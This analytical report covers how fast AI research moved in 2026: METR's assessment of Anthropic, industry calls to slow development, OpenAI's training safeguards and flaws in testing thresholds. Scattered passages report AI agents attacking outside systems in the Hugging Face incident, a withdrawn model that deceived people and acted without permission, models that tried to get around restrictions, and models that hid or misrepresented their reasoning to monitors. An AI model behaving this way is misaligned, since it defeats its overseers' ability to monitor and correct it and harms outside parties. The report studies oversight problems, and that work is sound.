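The figure of 1.4 is the best reason for caution. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or that Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do. METR did not choose between these explanations, which have different implications for the threshold.

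A doubled pace counts only if automation plausibly explains much of it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI alone would account for 80% of the 0.9 increase, raising the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. That would meet the requirement, but METR considered its estimate very uncertain and thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025.

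The finding is also narrower than some coverage implied. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but METR's estimate covers tasks with clear instructions and checkable answers, and research also involves choosing good questions and interpreting confusing results. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) stresses that METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. He warns that a naive extrapolation leads in less than a year to full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors with little human help. A bottleneck could still exist, however, and much of the evidence that might help outsiders judge whether one does is redacted.

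### Met on expectation

Anthropic's filings for its planned share sale show how quickly its view changed that autumn. On October 26 it warned investors that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until afterwards. By November 2 it had added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 6, the day after METR's assessment came out, Cotra (2026) concluded from it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence.

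Four days later, Anthropic announced in another filing that it had met the threshold. It based this judgment on its overall pace and its expectations of future models, not on its current models. In the same filing, it removed a sentence stating that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic had ruled out the other route to the threshold because that model did not seem close to replacing all of the company's researchers.

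If Anthropic waited for benchmark scores to prove that research had sped up, it would add protections too late, because scores reflect faster research only after the company has finished that research and trained a model with the results. Acting on a forecast avoids this delay, but outsiders can't check a forecast as they can check a score. Zinner points out that the filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when, and METR could not publish the company's forecasts. Anthropic also had a legal reason to disclose the risk early, since it was asking investors for money. The announcement is good evidence that the company takes the possibility of acceleration seriously, but it doesn't establish that AI progress has doubled.

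### What Anthropic must now do

Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop training or releasing models. Under Anthropic's current policy, it plans to:

- carry out ambitious research into protecting its systems from the best-resourced attackers
- record all critical AI-development work and use AI to search the records for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or models
- test its models systematically for dangerous tendencies, including by examining their internal workings
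- become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug-bounty programmes together
- report its progress, with review by at least one outside expert.

These are substantial projects, and Anthropic listed all of them in February, so it had more than eight months to prepare. Some have no simple test for whether they are complete. The plan to use AI to monitor research also depends on trustworthy monitoring systems, and the company warns that people may struggle to understand and control parts of its work.

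Anthropic recommends much more for the industry as a whole. A developer at this threshold should be able to argue convincingly that neither a leading state nor any insider, including the chief executive, could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. It should also be able to show that its models are unlikely to cause one by themselves. Anthropic expects the security part to require roughly RAND's second-highest security level. It promises to meet this standard only if the situation with its rivals triggers one of its promises to delay.

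The same announcement would have had stronger consequences under the May 2025 policy. Anthropic would have needed safeguards in place before training or deploying a model over the threshold, unless it used its exception for competitors. It replaced that policy 259 days before announcing that it had met the new threshold. The company paused general releases of new frontier models in November, but its listed plans for this threshold did not require it to do so.

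The announcement also leaves it unclear which of the remaining promises now apply. Anthropic must obtain a full external review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, and its promises of delay also concern such models. The policy counts a model as highly capable if the company concludes that it crosses the AI-research threshold. But Anthropic based its announcement on future models and its overall pace, and it has not named any model that crosses the threshold. In November it was still "evaluating the implications" of its decision.

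## The calls to slow down in autumn 2026

In the autumn of 2026, leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic asked their industry to slow down. They called this "pacing", meaning slowing capability growth without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. Both companies kept launching models in the following weeks, but by the end of November each had also paused some of its most advanced work.

Their employees had asked first, in July, when more than 1,100 people at frontier developers, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists the objections that quickly followed. Critics suspected the industry of seeking rules that would favour it, thought the signatories were naive about China, and asked why companies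 needed the government to stop work they could stop themselves.

### The September essays

On September 6, three days after the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the essay *An Alien Mind*. According to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026), Pachocki warned that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He expected chain-of-thought monitoring to keep losing value, and hoped that, until shared safety standards existed, voluntary slowdowns would become common. He also wanted governments and outside auditors to enforce the safety frameworks that companies now follow voluntarily.

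Pachocki's best argument for continuing quickly was that people would need much smarter models to build defences against dangerous AI. Kahn calls this circular because it makes more powerful AI the answer to the danger of powerful AI. A company could avoid this problem by building defences with models it can still monitor, but those defences might not be good enough against a less careful rival's stronger model. On the same day, OpenAI reported that its research organisation was getting 3.1 days of work from AI agents for every day of human work.

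Within a week, Amodei (2026) published his own essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that AI's growing ability to build its successors had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. The second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems in the Hugging Face incident. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents with similar motives could take over the entire internet.

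He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each company gives outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this by itself.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
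3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

The step that Anthropic promised to take alone is meant to let outsiders check whether a company that promises to slow down has done so, but it does not itself slow anything down. Ten days before Amodei's essay, after earlier temporary pauses, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not just ad hoc decisions.

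Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when campaigners first called for a pause, because researchers could not have used the time well. Models then could not act coherently as agents, and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in revealing ways, so he believes an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

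This is a reasonable argument about alignment research, but governments could have used the time to write laws, and companies could have used it to improve their security, without waiting for a model that deceives people. Anthropic also found a use for extra time in that period. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company had held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it wasn't sure the model was safe.

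Sam Altman replied that he agreed with Amodei and that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI in recent weeks (Gupta, 2026, *Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call*). Altman expected progress to remain rapid but thought it should be "slower than it otherwise could be". OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators too. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, wrote "Dario is right". That summer, he had suggested giving competitors a week or two to examine each new model, because they have the expertise and a motive to find faults. Competitors would also have a motive to exaggerate the faults they found.

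*Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) collected other responses. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with the direction but said the details needed work. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed "deliberate pacing" but did not want a handful of companies to control it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejected a coordinated slowdown. He argued that each company already has the responsibility, the incentive and the ability to train its models safely. Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia thought market forces were enough.

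The split partly follows commercial interests. A slowdown would help OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their lead, while Meta had only returned to releasing frontier models in April, and Nvidia makes its money by selling AI chips. Both sides may still be sincere. Zuckerberg is right that a company can slow down alone, but his argument assumes that companies will do so even when a rival does not. The competitor clause in OpenAI's safety framework, however, lets the company weaken its safeguards under certain conditions if a rival's are weaker.

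### Five models in eight days

Less than two weeks after Amodei's essay, Anthropic and OpenAI began a series of launches. The newsletter Last Week in AI (2026) described these as a race to release smarter and cheaper models.

| Date in 2026 | Model | What the developer advertised |
|---|---|---|
| September 22 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 40% cheaper than Opus 5, and as good as Claude Fable 5.1 at most work |
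| September 22, 90 minutes later | GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Half the price of the GPT-5.6 series |
| September 28 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30% faster than Sonnet 5 |
| September 29 | GPT-6.1 Sol | Close to GPT-6 Astra at programming and professional work, for a fifth of the price |

OpenAI may have timed its launch on September 22 to take attention away from Anthropic's. But it can't have skipped much testing in 90 minutes, and if Sol and Luna were already finished and waiting for release, the rivalry may have delayed them. No evidence has appeared that either company moved a date forward or cut its preparation.

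The launches were also compatible with pacing as Amodei defined it. He wanted to slow improvements in capability, and the developers advertised these models mainly as cheaper or faster ways to get abilities that customers could already buy. METR and another outside group, Frontier Design, tested Opus 5.5 before its release. Anthropic reported that the model tried to get around restrictions 85% less often than Opus 5.

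Cheaper models can still increase the danger by spreading abilities that only expensive models used to have. Last Week in AI reports that Sonnet 5.5 was the first of Anthropic's mid-priced models to need the same cyber safeguards as its larger ones, because the company rated its hacking ability comparable to Opus 5's. Cheaper models may also speed up research. OpenAI's median researcher was spending more than $600 a day on AI agents in August, and if running costs fall by half, the same money buys twice as much work.

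The September launches are therefore better evidence of a price war than of a race to build the most capable model. The competition benefited customers, and it spread existing dangers faster than it created new ones.

OpenAI also gave up a more capable model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that month. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had scrapped it after internal testers found more deception and a tendency to act without asking permission. If OpenAI had released it alongside GPT-6.1 Sol, its top model would have had a successor after 26 days, rather than the 75 days customers waited for GPT-6.2 Astra. The decision is some of the clearest evidence that safety concerns can outweigh competition, since Anthropic had launched two models in the previous week. But OpenAI continued to improve the Astra series and released a stronger version seven weeks later.

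### OpenAI's new requirements

At the end of September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after more reports of its agents behaving unexpectedly, and it also published guidelines for training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that a developer should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The long-term aim is a safety case, a complete argument from evidence like those used for aircraft and nuclear power stations, though OpenAI concedes that AI companies can't yet match that rigour.

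Under the guidelines, several senior people, such as the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the argument, and any of them can veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) adds that the managers in charge of a run should answer for its safety in their performance reviews. If staff do not acknowledge a serious safety alert in time, the run should pause automatically. These rules could weaken the effect of outside competition on decisions within the company, because a manager who wants to finish quickly can't overrule a colleague's objection. But all the reviewers work for OpenAI and share its interest in keeping up with competitors.

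By November 18, OpenAI was monitoring every internal use of its models that involved tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). The company had concluded that isolated computers alone could not contain its most capable models.

Four days later, Pachocki proposed that all developers promise not to exceed common limits until they understand their models better and have better tools for monitoring them. The limits would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). If a model gives probabilities p₁, p₂, … to the N pieces of text that actually come next, its perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N). A model that gives each correct piece a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and a perfect predictor has a perplexity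 of 1.

The scores OpenAI published for its own models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for the newest. Ordinary perplexity can't go below 1, so the company must be using another scale, perhaps a logarithmic one. A shared limit would be meaningful only if rivals used the same scale and the same test text.

Perplexity is useful for pacing because developers can measure it during pretraining, so a limit would apply even to models that the public never sees. But reinforcement learning can later add dangerous abilities without improving a model's predictions of ordinary text, which may be why Pachocki wants to use other measurements too. He did not propose a number for the first limit or a start date.

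Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in a company post at the end of November. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises their argument that a company that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors. They proposed basing the first check on how well people can monitor a model, but did not specify what a company must do to pass.

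### The antitrust suit

Shared limits are also legally risky, because US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back what they sell. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

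The subscribers would have to show that the companies made an agreement, and similar public statements by several executives are weak evidence of one. Four days after the suit, Anthropic and OpenAI launched competing models within 90 minutes of each other, which suggests they were still competing. But price cuts don't fully answer the suit, because it concerns the pace of development.

Even a weak suit can discourage companies from making the promises that would help most. A company can lawfully pause by itself, but it has no assurance that others will follow. A promise such as "We will stop if you stop" would give that assurance, but it would also be much better evidence for the plaintiffs. A law that set the same limits for everyone would avoid the problem, since companies would be obeying a rule instead of making a deal.

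### Anthropic's delay and pause

On November 30, Amodei published a second essay, in which he proposed legislation and described what Anthropic was already doing. Some coverage treated the company's measures as a single six-week delay. For example, Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes a delay to the release of Anthropic's latest model, though the six weeks applied to pretraining. There were four separate measures:

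- Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and may extend the delay if it is not satisfied by then.
- It paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Amodei gave no end date.
- It delayed full internal deployment of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.
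- As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research into more capable ones.

Anthropic also moved staff. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that dozens of technical employees had already switched to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 others were following from the teams that build models. These moves may matter more than the dates, because those people will no longer be making models more capable.

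According to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, eleven days after it joined the stock market. The rise counts against the idea that shareholders will always punish caution, but its cause is uncertain. Rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption had spread over the weekend, and investors may have read the delay as a sign that the company's models were very powerful. Any loss of customers would take longer to appear.

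Outsiders can't easily tell how much work the delay displaced. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on post-training anyway. Another cited the staff moves as a sign that the company was making a real sacrifice. The embedded evaluators, who already include METR, could settle the question if Anthropic showed them the original schedule and let them publish their findings.

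### Six weeks or three days

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another, and their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to twelve months. Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month lead by Anthropic over a rival, and between an eighth and a quarter of a six-to-twelve-month lead over China.

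The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reached a very different figure. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports results from the group's model of AI progress, which estimates how long each measure would delay certain levels of AI ability. The figures are medians with wide ranges.

| Measure | Modelled delay |
|---|---|
| One six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities: 2 to 3 days |
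| 14-day wait, if Anthropic keeps using it | Full automation of AI research: about 2 weeks. Nearly all white-collar work: about 4 weeks |
| 60-to-90-day wait for every improvement, from January 2027 | Full automation of AI research: about 2 months. Nearly all white-collar work: 3.5 to 5 months |

The pretraining delay has so little effect in the model because Anthropic's research continues. During the six weeks, researchers can still look for better methods and use the company's computers for other experiments. The training run that starts in January can use what they learned, so it should produce a better AI system than one started in November. Only 2 to 3 days of the 42-day delay remain, or about 6%. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay.

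A waiting period works differently because it applies again with each new model. It also interrupts the feedback that worries Amodei, in which each model helps researchers build the next, so 14 days can have a larger effect than six weeks. Amodei has proposed a legally required wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic's trial is at most a quarter of the length he thinks the industry needs.

Amodei was comparing the delay with the distance between competitors, while Lifland was estimating when dangerous AI would arrive. If others kept going, a company could give up much of its lead without changing that arrival date. But if Lifland is right that research recovers most of the lost time, Anthropic also gave up less than six weeks of its lead.

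The delay could be useful even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as they would have without it. Anthropic's stated purpose was to improve security and alignment before training the model, and better protection against theft would be valuable as soon as the weights exist. The value of the six weeks therefore depends more on what Anthropic finishes by January than on how many days they add to the forecast arrival of dangerous capabilities.

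### The race to the top

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) defends Anthropic's place among the leading developers as part of a "race to the top". The company tries to show that careful practices are compatible with success, which gives rivals a reason to copy them. His main example is recruitment. He asks candidates who choose Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

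There is some evidence that this works. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise of embedded evaluators within days and signed its first agreements in November. But OpenAI had its own reasons to want outside scrutiny after the summer's security incidents, so Anthropic's example may have affected the timing more than the decision.

Amodei concedes that the strategy has a drawback, because a company at the front can pull others towards better practices with more force but also accelerates the field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic is therefore racing to superintelligence so that it can also race to the top, and that it encourages rivals to do both. He considers Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate", so getting other companies to match them would not justify the extra speed. He also points out, as Amodei admits, that a company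 in second place can still set an example.

Mowshowitz has the better argument on that last point. Competitors can copy a safety practice whether or not its inventor has the strongest model, and Anthropic doesn't need its lead to publish research or admit evaluators. Amodei would reply that job candidates, customers and politicians pay more attention to the leader. The case for staying at the front depends on how much more attention they pay, which nobody has measured.

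The AI Futures Project wants to go much further than pacing. It would have American companies pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that they are serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and was determined to race, the companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. The project accepts in *How to pace the US frontier* that domestic regulation may be a good place to start.

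Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from the technology, and he believes companies can build it safely. In an earlier essay, he argued that if democratic countries slowed down, authoritarian ones would keep going. He now supports slowing down, along with export controls to protect the American lead and safety talks with China.

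The two sides disagree most about how long the safety work will take. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, while Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will require many years. If the American lead over China is six to twelve months, even one extra year would use up all of it, unless export controls widen the lead or China slows down too. International cooperation is therefore closer to a requirement of Amodei's plan than its position as the third step suggests.

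A pause before negotiations has the same problem, but it is more immediate because six months of unsuccessful talks could use up the whole lead. The Project responds that its plan allows companies to resume. That would limit the loss if they could tell in time that the talks had failed.

The companies and the Project also disagree about how to slow down. Amodei prefers to block training or deployment when a model reaches a capability threshold without adequate safeguards, because this rewards companies for improving safety. The Project would cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. A cap would slow careful and careless companies alike, but regulators could check compliance with it more easily than they could judge whether safeguards are adequate. The biology tests of 2025 also showed how hard it can be to establish that a model has reached a threshold.

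### When releases stop

A pause in public releases mainly protects against misuse by customers. The developer can still train more capable models, use them for its own research and let them run for long periods with access to its systems. The models can still be stolen, and they can still attack outside systems, as OpenAI's agents did that summer.

For *AI employees sound alarm*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They told her that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. According to her sources, the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for human monitors. Some people wanted to keep such models for internal use only, while others thought the companies should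 stop training new ones. OpenAI told her that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

These sources were anonymous, but Anthropic did not dismiss the concern. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", a spokesperson told Mills, adding that the company's responsibility begins in training.

If companies keep their best models to themselves, release intervals will grow longer even if research speeds up. Competition could also continue out of public view. A company would gain an advantage by having a model that is better at research than its rivals' models, and it could earn money without selling access to that model, for example by selling scientific discoveries or finished software. The public would share some of the benefits but would have less chance to discover the model's faults, and a few companies would have abilities that nobody else could use.

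Anthropic's 14-day wait and its limits on internal deployment therefore address the problem more directly than its release pause does. They restrict how the company uses a model it has already trained, and that use is where faster research begins. But the wait is short and experimental, and it applies to only one company.

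## Whether small steps make a threshold safer to cross

OpenAI has long argued that releasing models in small, frequent steps makes them safer because the company and society can learn from each release. It calls this policy iterative deployment. Critics reply that a company can pass a dangerous level of ability this way without any single release looking serious enough to stop.

### The case for releasing often

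OpenAI was more cautious in 2019, when it at first withheld GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared misuse. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in early 2025, explains that the company once expected a sudden jump to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at all cognitive tasks. Developers could prepare for such a jump only by treating weak models with more caution than they seemed to need. OpenAI now expects AGI to be one point in a series of steadily more useful systems. If that is right, each system is the best available guide to the next, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

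Long gaps between releases have their own dangers. Kinniment and colleagues estimate that the time horizon of AI models, the length of task they complete with 50% success, doubles every 3.6 months. If a company kept two years of such progress to itself, its next public model would handle tasks about 100 times as long as its last one. Schools, employers, security teams and lawmakers would have to adjust all at once, whereas frequent releases would give them smaller changes to absorb. Frequent releases also let the developer see how people misuse a model while it can still do only limited damage, and design the next safeguards around real attacks.

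Recent experience supports part of this argument. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built to work alone for long periods revealed failures that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on those failures and added monitoring before restoring access. But it learned this without releasing the model to the public, so the episode is better evidence for cautious early trials than for frequent launches.

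OpenAI also qualifies its argument, warning that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. It expects that some future models may be too risky for general release. It might offer those models only to trusted users, as it later did with Astra's strongest cyber abilities.

### Failures that grow with the models

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, criticised the 2025 statement. According to Fortune (2025), he argued that it subtly biased OpenAI towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Such evidence is rare. In the summer of 2025, no developer could prove that its model had crossed the biology threshold, so a company that waited for proof before acting would have released every model without extra safeguards. OpenAI did add safeguards that summer, which suggests that its practice was more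 careful than Brundage feared.

David Robinson, who says he led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, made a broader criticism of trial and error when he resigned in the autumn of 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his view that it "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures grow as systems become more capable. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) gives his conclusion in its headline.

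OpenAI accepts much of the premise. In July it wrote that failures its tests miss "may carry greater consequences" as models take on longer tasks. Its answer is closer monitoring and limited early access, to catch failures before many people use the model. This works if the company notices quickly. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI learned of its agents' break-in only a week later, when they had already done damage outside the company.

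### Six small steps and one large one

Another objection concerns how companies decide which models need thorough testing. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, if a company releases a model every month, each model's time horizon will on average be 2^(1/3.6), or about 1.2, times as long as its predecessor's. If the company releases a model every six months, the ratio will be 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2, which is the same total increase as six monthly releases.

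Monthly steps used to be smaller. METR (2026) put the doubling time at around seven months for 2019 to 2025, which is equivalent to a monthly step of 1.1 times.

Suppose a company runs its full set of dangerous-capability tests only when a new model's time horizon is at least twice that of an earlier model. It has just fully tested a model with an 8-hour time horizon, and it now releases a new model every month.

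| Month | Time horizon | Multiple of the previous release | Multiple of the last fully tested model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 hours | | Fully tested |
| 1 | 9.7 hours | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 11.8 hours | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 14.3 hours | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 17.3 hours | 1.2 | 2.2, so the company runs the full tests |
| 5 | 21.0 hours | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 25.4 hours | 1.2 | 1.5 |

If the company compares each model with the previous release, it never runs the full tests again. By month 6 it is selling a model that can do tasks more than three times as long as the last fully tested model could. A competitor that made the same progress in one step would have had to run the full tests. If the company compares each model with the last one it fully tested, the small steps add up and the fourth release triggers the tests.

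Counting this way can still let a model cross a threshold without full tests. Suppose models become dangerous at a time horizon of 20 hours. The company fully tests the 17.3-hour model in month 4 and correctly finds it below the threshold. The next model crosses the threshold a month later, but the company won't run the full tests again until month 8, when the time horizon is 37 hours. A rule that allows a doubling between full tests is therefore safe only while the last tested model is below half the threshold, or 10 hours here. Above that, the company has to test after smaller steps. Since the tests give a range, it should also use the upper end.

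Measurement error affects the estimated growth rate of time horizons less than the estimated horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every version, so they would still grow by a factor of about 1.2 each month. But a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, which is more than four months of progress at the current pace.

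An error that affects all models equally cancels out when a tester divides one model's time horizon by another's, but not when the tester compares a model with a fixed threshold. This is a legitimate reason to compare a new model with an older one that testers know well, but the older one doesn't have to be the latest release.

### What current policies count from

This flaw affects decisions about when to test and judgments that compare a model with those already on sale. Competitor clauses can lead developers to lower safeguards in small steps for much the same reason. A capability threshold avoids the flaw when it refers to a fixed level, as OpenAI's High threshold for biology does.

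*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's finding that nine of twelve published safety policies include requirements on how often the developer must evaluate its models. A schedule helps because the next test comes due no matter how small the steps since the last one have been.

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. Between reports, it must analyse a new public model only if it is significantly more capable than the models already covered. Small steps add up because each new model is compared with those already analysed, though the company still has to judge what "significantly" means. The schedule limits how much progress can build up between reports. At METR's doubling time, time horizons grow by a factor of 1.8 in three months and 3.2 in six, so a six-month gap between reports allows as much progress as a six-month gap between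 releases.

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed safety documentation for every frontier reinforcement learning run, whatever the size of the step. Whether this prevents gradual drift will depend on the baseline each document uses. If the case for safety is mainly that the new run is only slightly riskier than the last, risk can still build up from run to run.

### A threshold that fast releases could never reach

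Anterola and colleagues ran into a related flaw while designing a common threshold for AI research. They wanted a threshold that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all implicitly accepted, so they looked for the least demanding reading of the three companies' policies. OpenAI's framework describes a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's describes double the usual pace, and Google DeepMind's describes a substantial acceleration over historical rates.

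The first two versions both amount to 12 extra months of progress. Three months at five times the usual pace bring 15 months of progress, and a year at double the pace brings 24. Anterola and colleagues chose the fivefold version because meeting it takes a more capable AI than meeting either of the others, so a company that accepted one of those should accept it too.

To make this measurable, they use a company's scores on a capability index. If model n has a score of Cₙ and comes out at time tₙ, its rate of improvement over the company's previous best model is

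rₙ = (Cₙ − Cₙ₋₁) / (tₙ − tₙ₋₁).

The test compares rₙ with r₀, the company's rate in a fixed earlier period. In the first version of the test, a company crosses the threshold if rₙ/r₀ is at least 5 and the two models are at least three months apart. The three-month gap is meant to show that the acceleration has lasted.

But if the company releases a better model every two months, no two consecutive models are three months apart, so it could improve at 50 times the old pace and still not meet the conditions. This problem is realistic, since OpenAI released each numbered version from GPT-5.1 to GPT-6.2 less than three months after the previous one.

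The repair is to look further back. The rate becomes

rₙ,ₖ = (Cₙ − Cₙ₋ₖ) / (tₙ − tₙ₋ₖ),

where k is the number of models to go back, and the developer picks an earlier model that came out at least three months before the new one. For GPT-6.2, that would mean going back past GPT-6 Astra, which was 75 days older, to GPT-5.6, which was 131 days older.

Anterola and colleagues applied the test to Claude Mythos Preview, using approximate scores from Anthropic's version of Epoch's index. They set r₀ to the rate of increase between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about 16.4 points a year.

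| Mythos Preview compared with | Days between them | Points gained | Points a year | Multiple of r₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61 | 9 | 53.9 | 3.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 134 | 16 | 43.6 | 2.7 |

Opus 4.6 was too recent for the three-month condition, so the second row applies. Mythos Preview scored 16 points higher than Opus 4.5, well short of the roughly 30 points needed to reach the threshold.

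The baseline has to stay fixed for the same reason that the count toward a full test should start from the last full test. A company's pace might double every year, from 16 points a year to 32, 64 and then 128. If the company compares each year with the one before, it will always report a twofold increase and never reach the fivefold threshold. Measured against the original 16 points, its pace passes the threshold in the third year of doubling, when it is eight times the original.

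Even the repaired test can give a late warning. A company could delay a release to avoid crossing the threshold, so Anterola and colleagues would prefer to use the date a model became available internally. They also suggest that outside audits may be necessary. The warning can also be late because a new model's score reflects work done before that model could help with research. By the time a company crosses the threshold, its progress may already be faster than the score indicates.

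### Small on which scale

All these rules assume that testers can tell a small step from a large one. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody can do this reliably. Measuring the size of a step requires a scale on which each extra point means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same change in temperature. Benchmark scores don't work that way, so a small rise in score may correspond to a large rise in what a model can do.

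This can happen with cyberattacks, because an attacker usually has to complete many stages in a row. Anterola and colleagues model the chance of a successful attack as the product of the chances at each stage, using results from a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into. If a model completes each step 90% of the time, it will finish all 32 in about 3% of attempts. At 95% per step it finishes 19% of the time, and at 99%, 72%. Steady improvement at each step can therefore look like a sudden jump in successful attacks, though these figures exaggerate the effect because real attackers can retry a failed step.

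Something similar may have happened with OpenAI's models. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into the British institute's Zero Energy network, and Astra, released 56 days later, succeeded in every completed run. At the average pace, time horizons would have grown by a factor of only about 1.4 between the two releases. Iterative deployment is supposed to prevent jumps like this, but here the danger increased greatly even though the releases were close together.

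Larger steps would not have helped, because they would have made the jump even larger. Testing a model halfway between the two might have given a warning, but only if testers had measured how far it got into the network. If they had recorded only success or failure, they might have seen no warning until the model was already dangerous.

### Tests that fall behind

Small steps improve safety only if tests keep up with them. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a mathematical model of what happens when they don't. It places danger on a single scale and assumes that an AI model fails every test above its true level. Below that level, each test may detect what the AI model can do or miss it. The testers' estimate is the highest level that any test detects, so it can be too low but never too high.

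The detection rate, k, measures the quality of the tests. If k is the same at every level, the chance of missing a crossing is e^(−k(y − y*)), where y* is the threshold and y is the model's true level. The tests underestimate danger by about 1/k on average. Bova and colleagues compare strong tests (k = 2) with weak ones (k = 0.5) on a scale from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5 and danger rising by one level per period.

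| | Strong tests | Weak tests |
|---|---|---|
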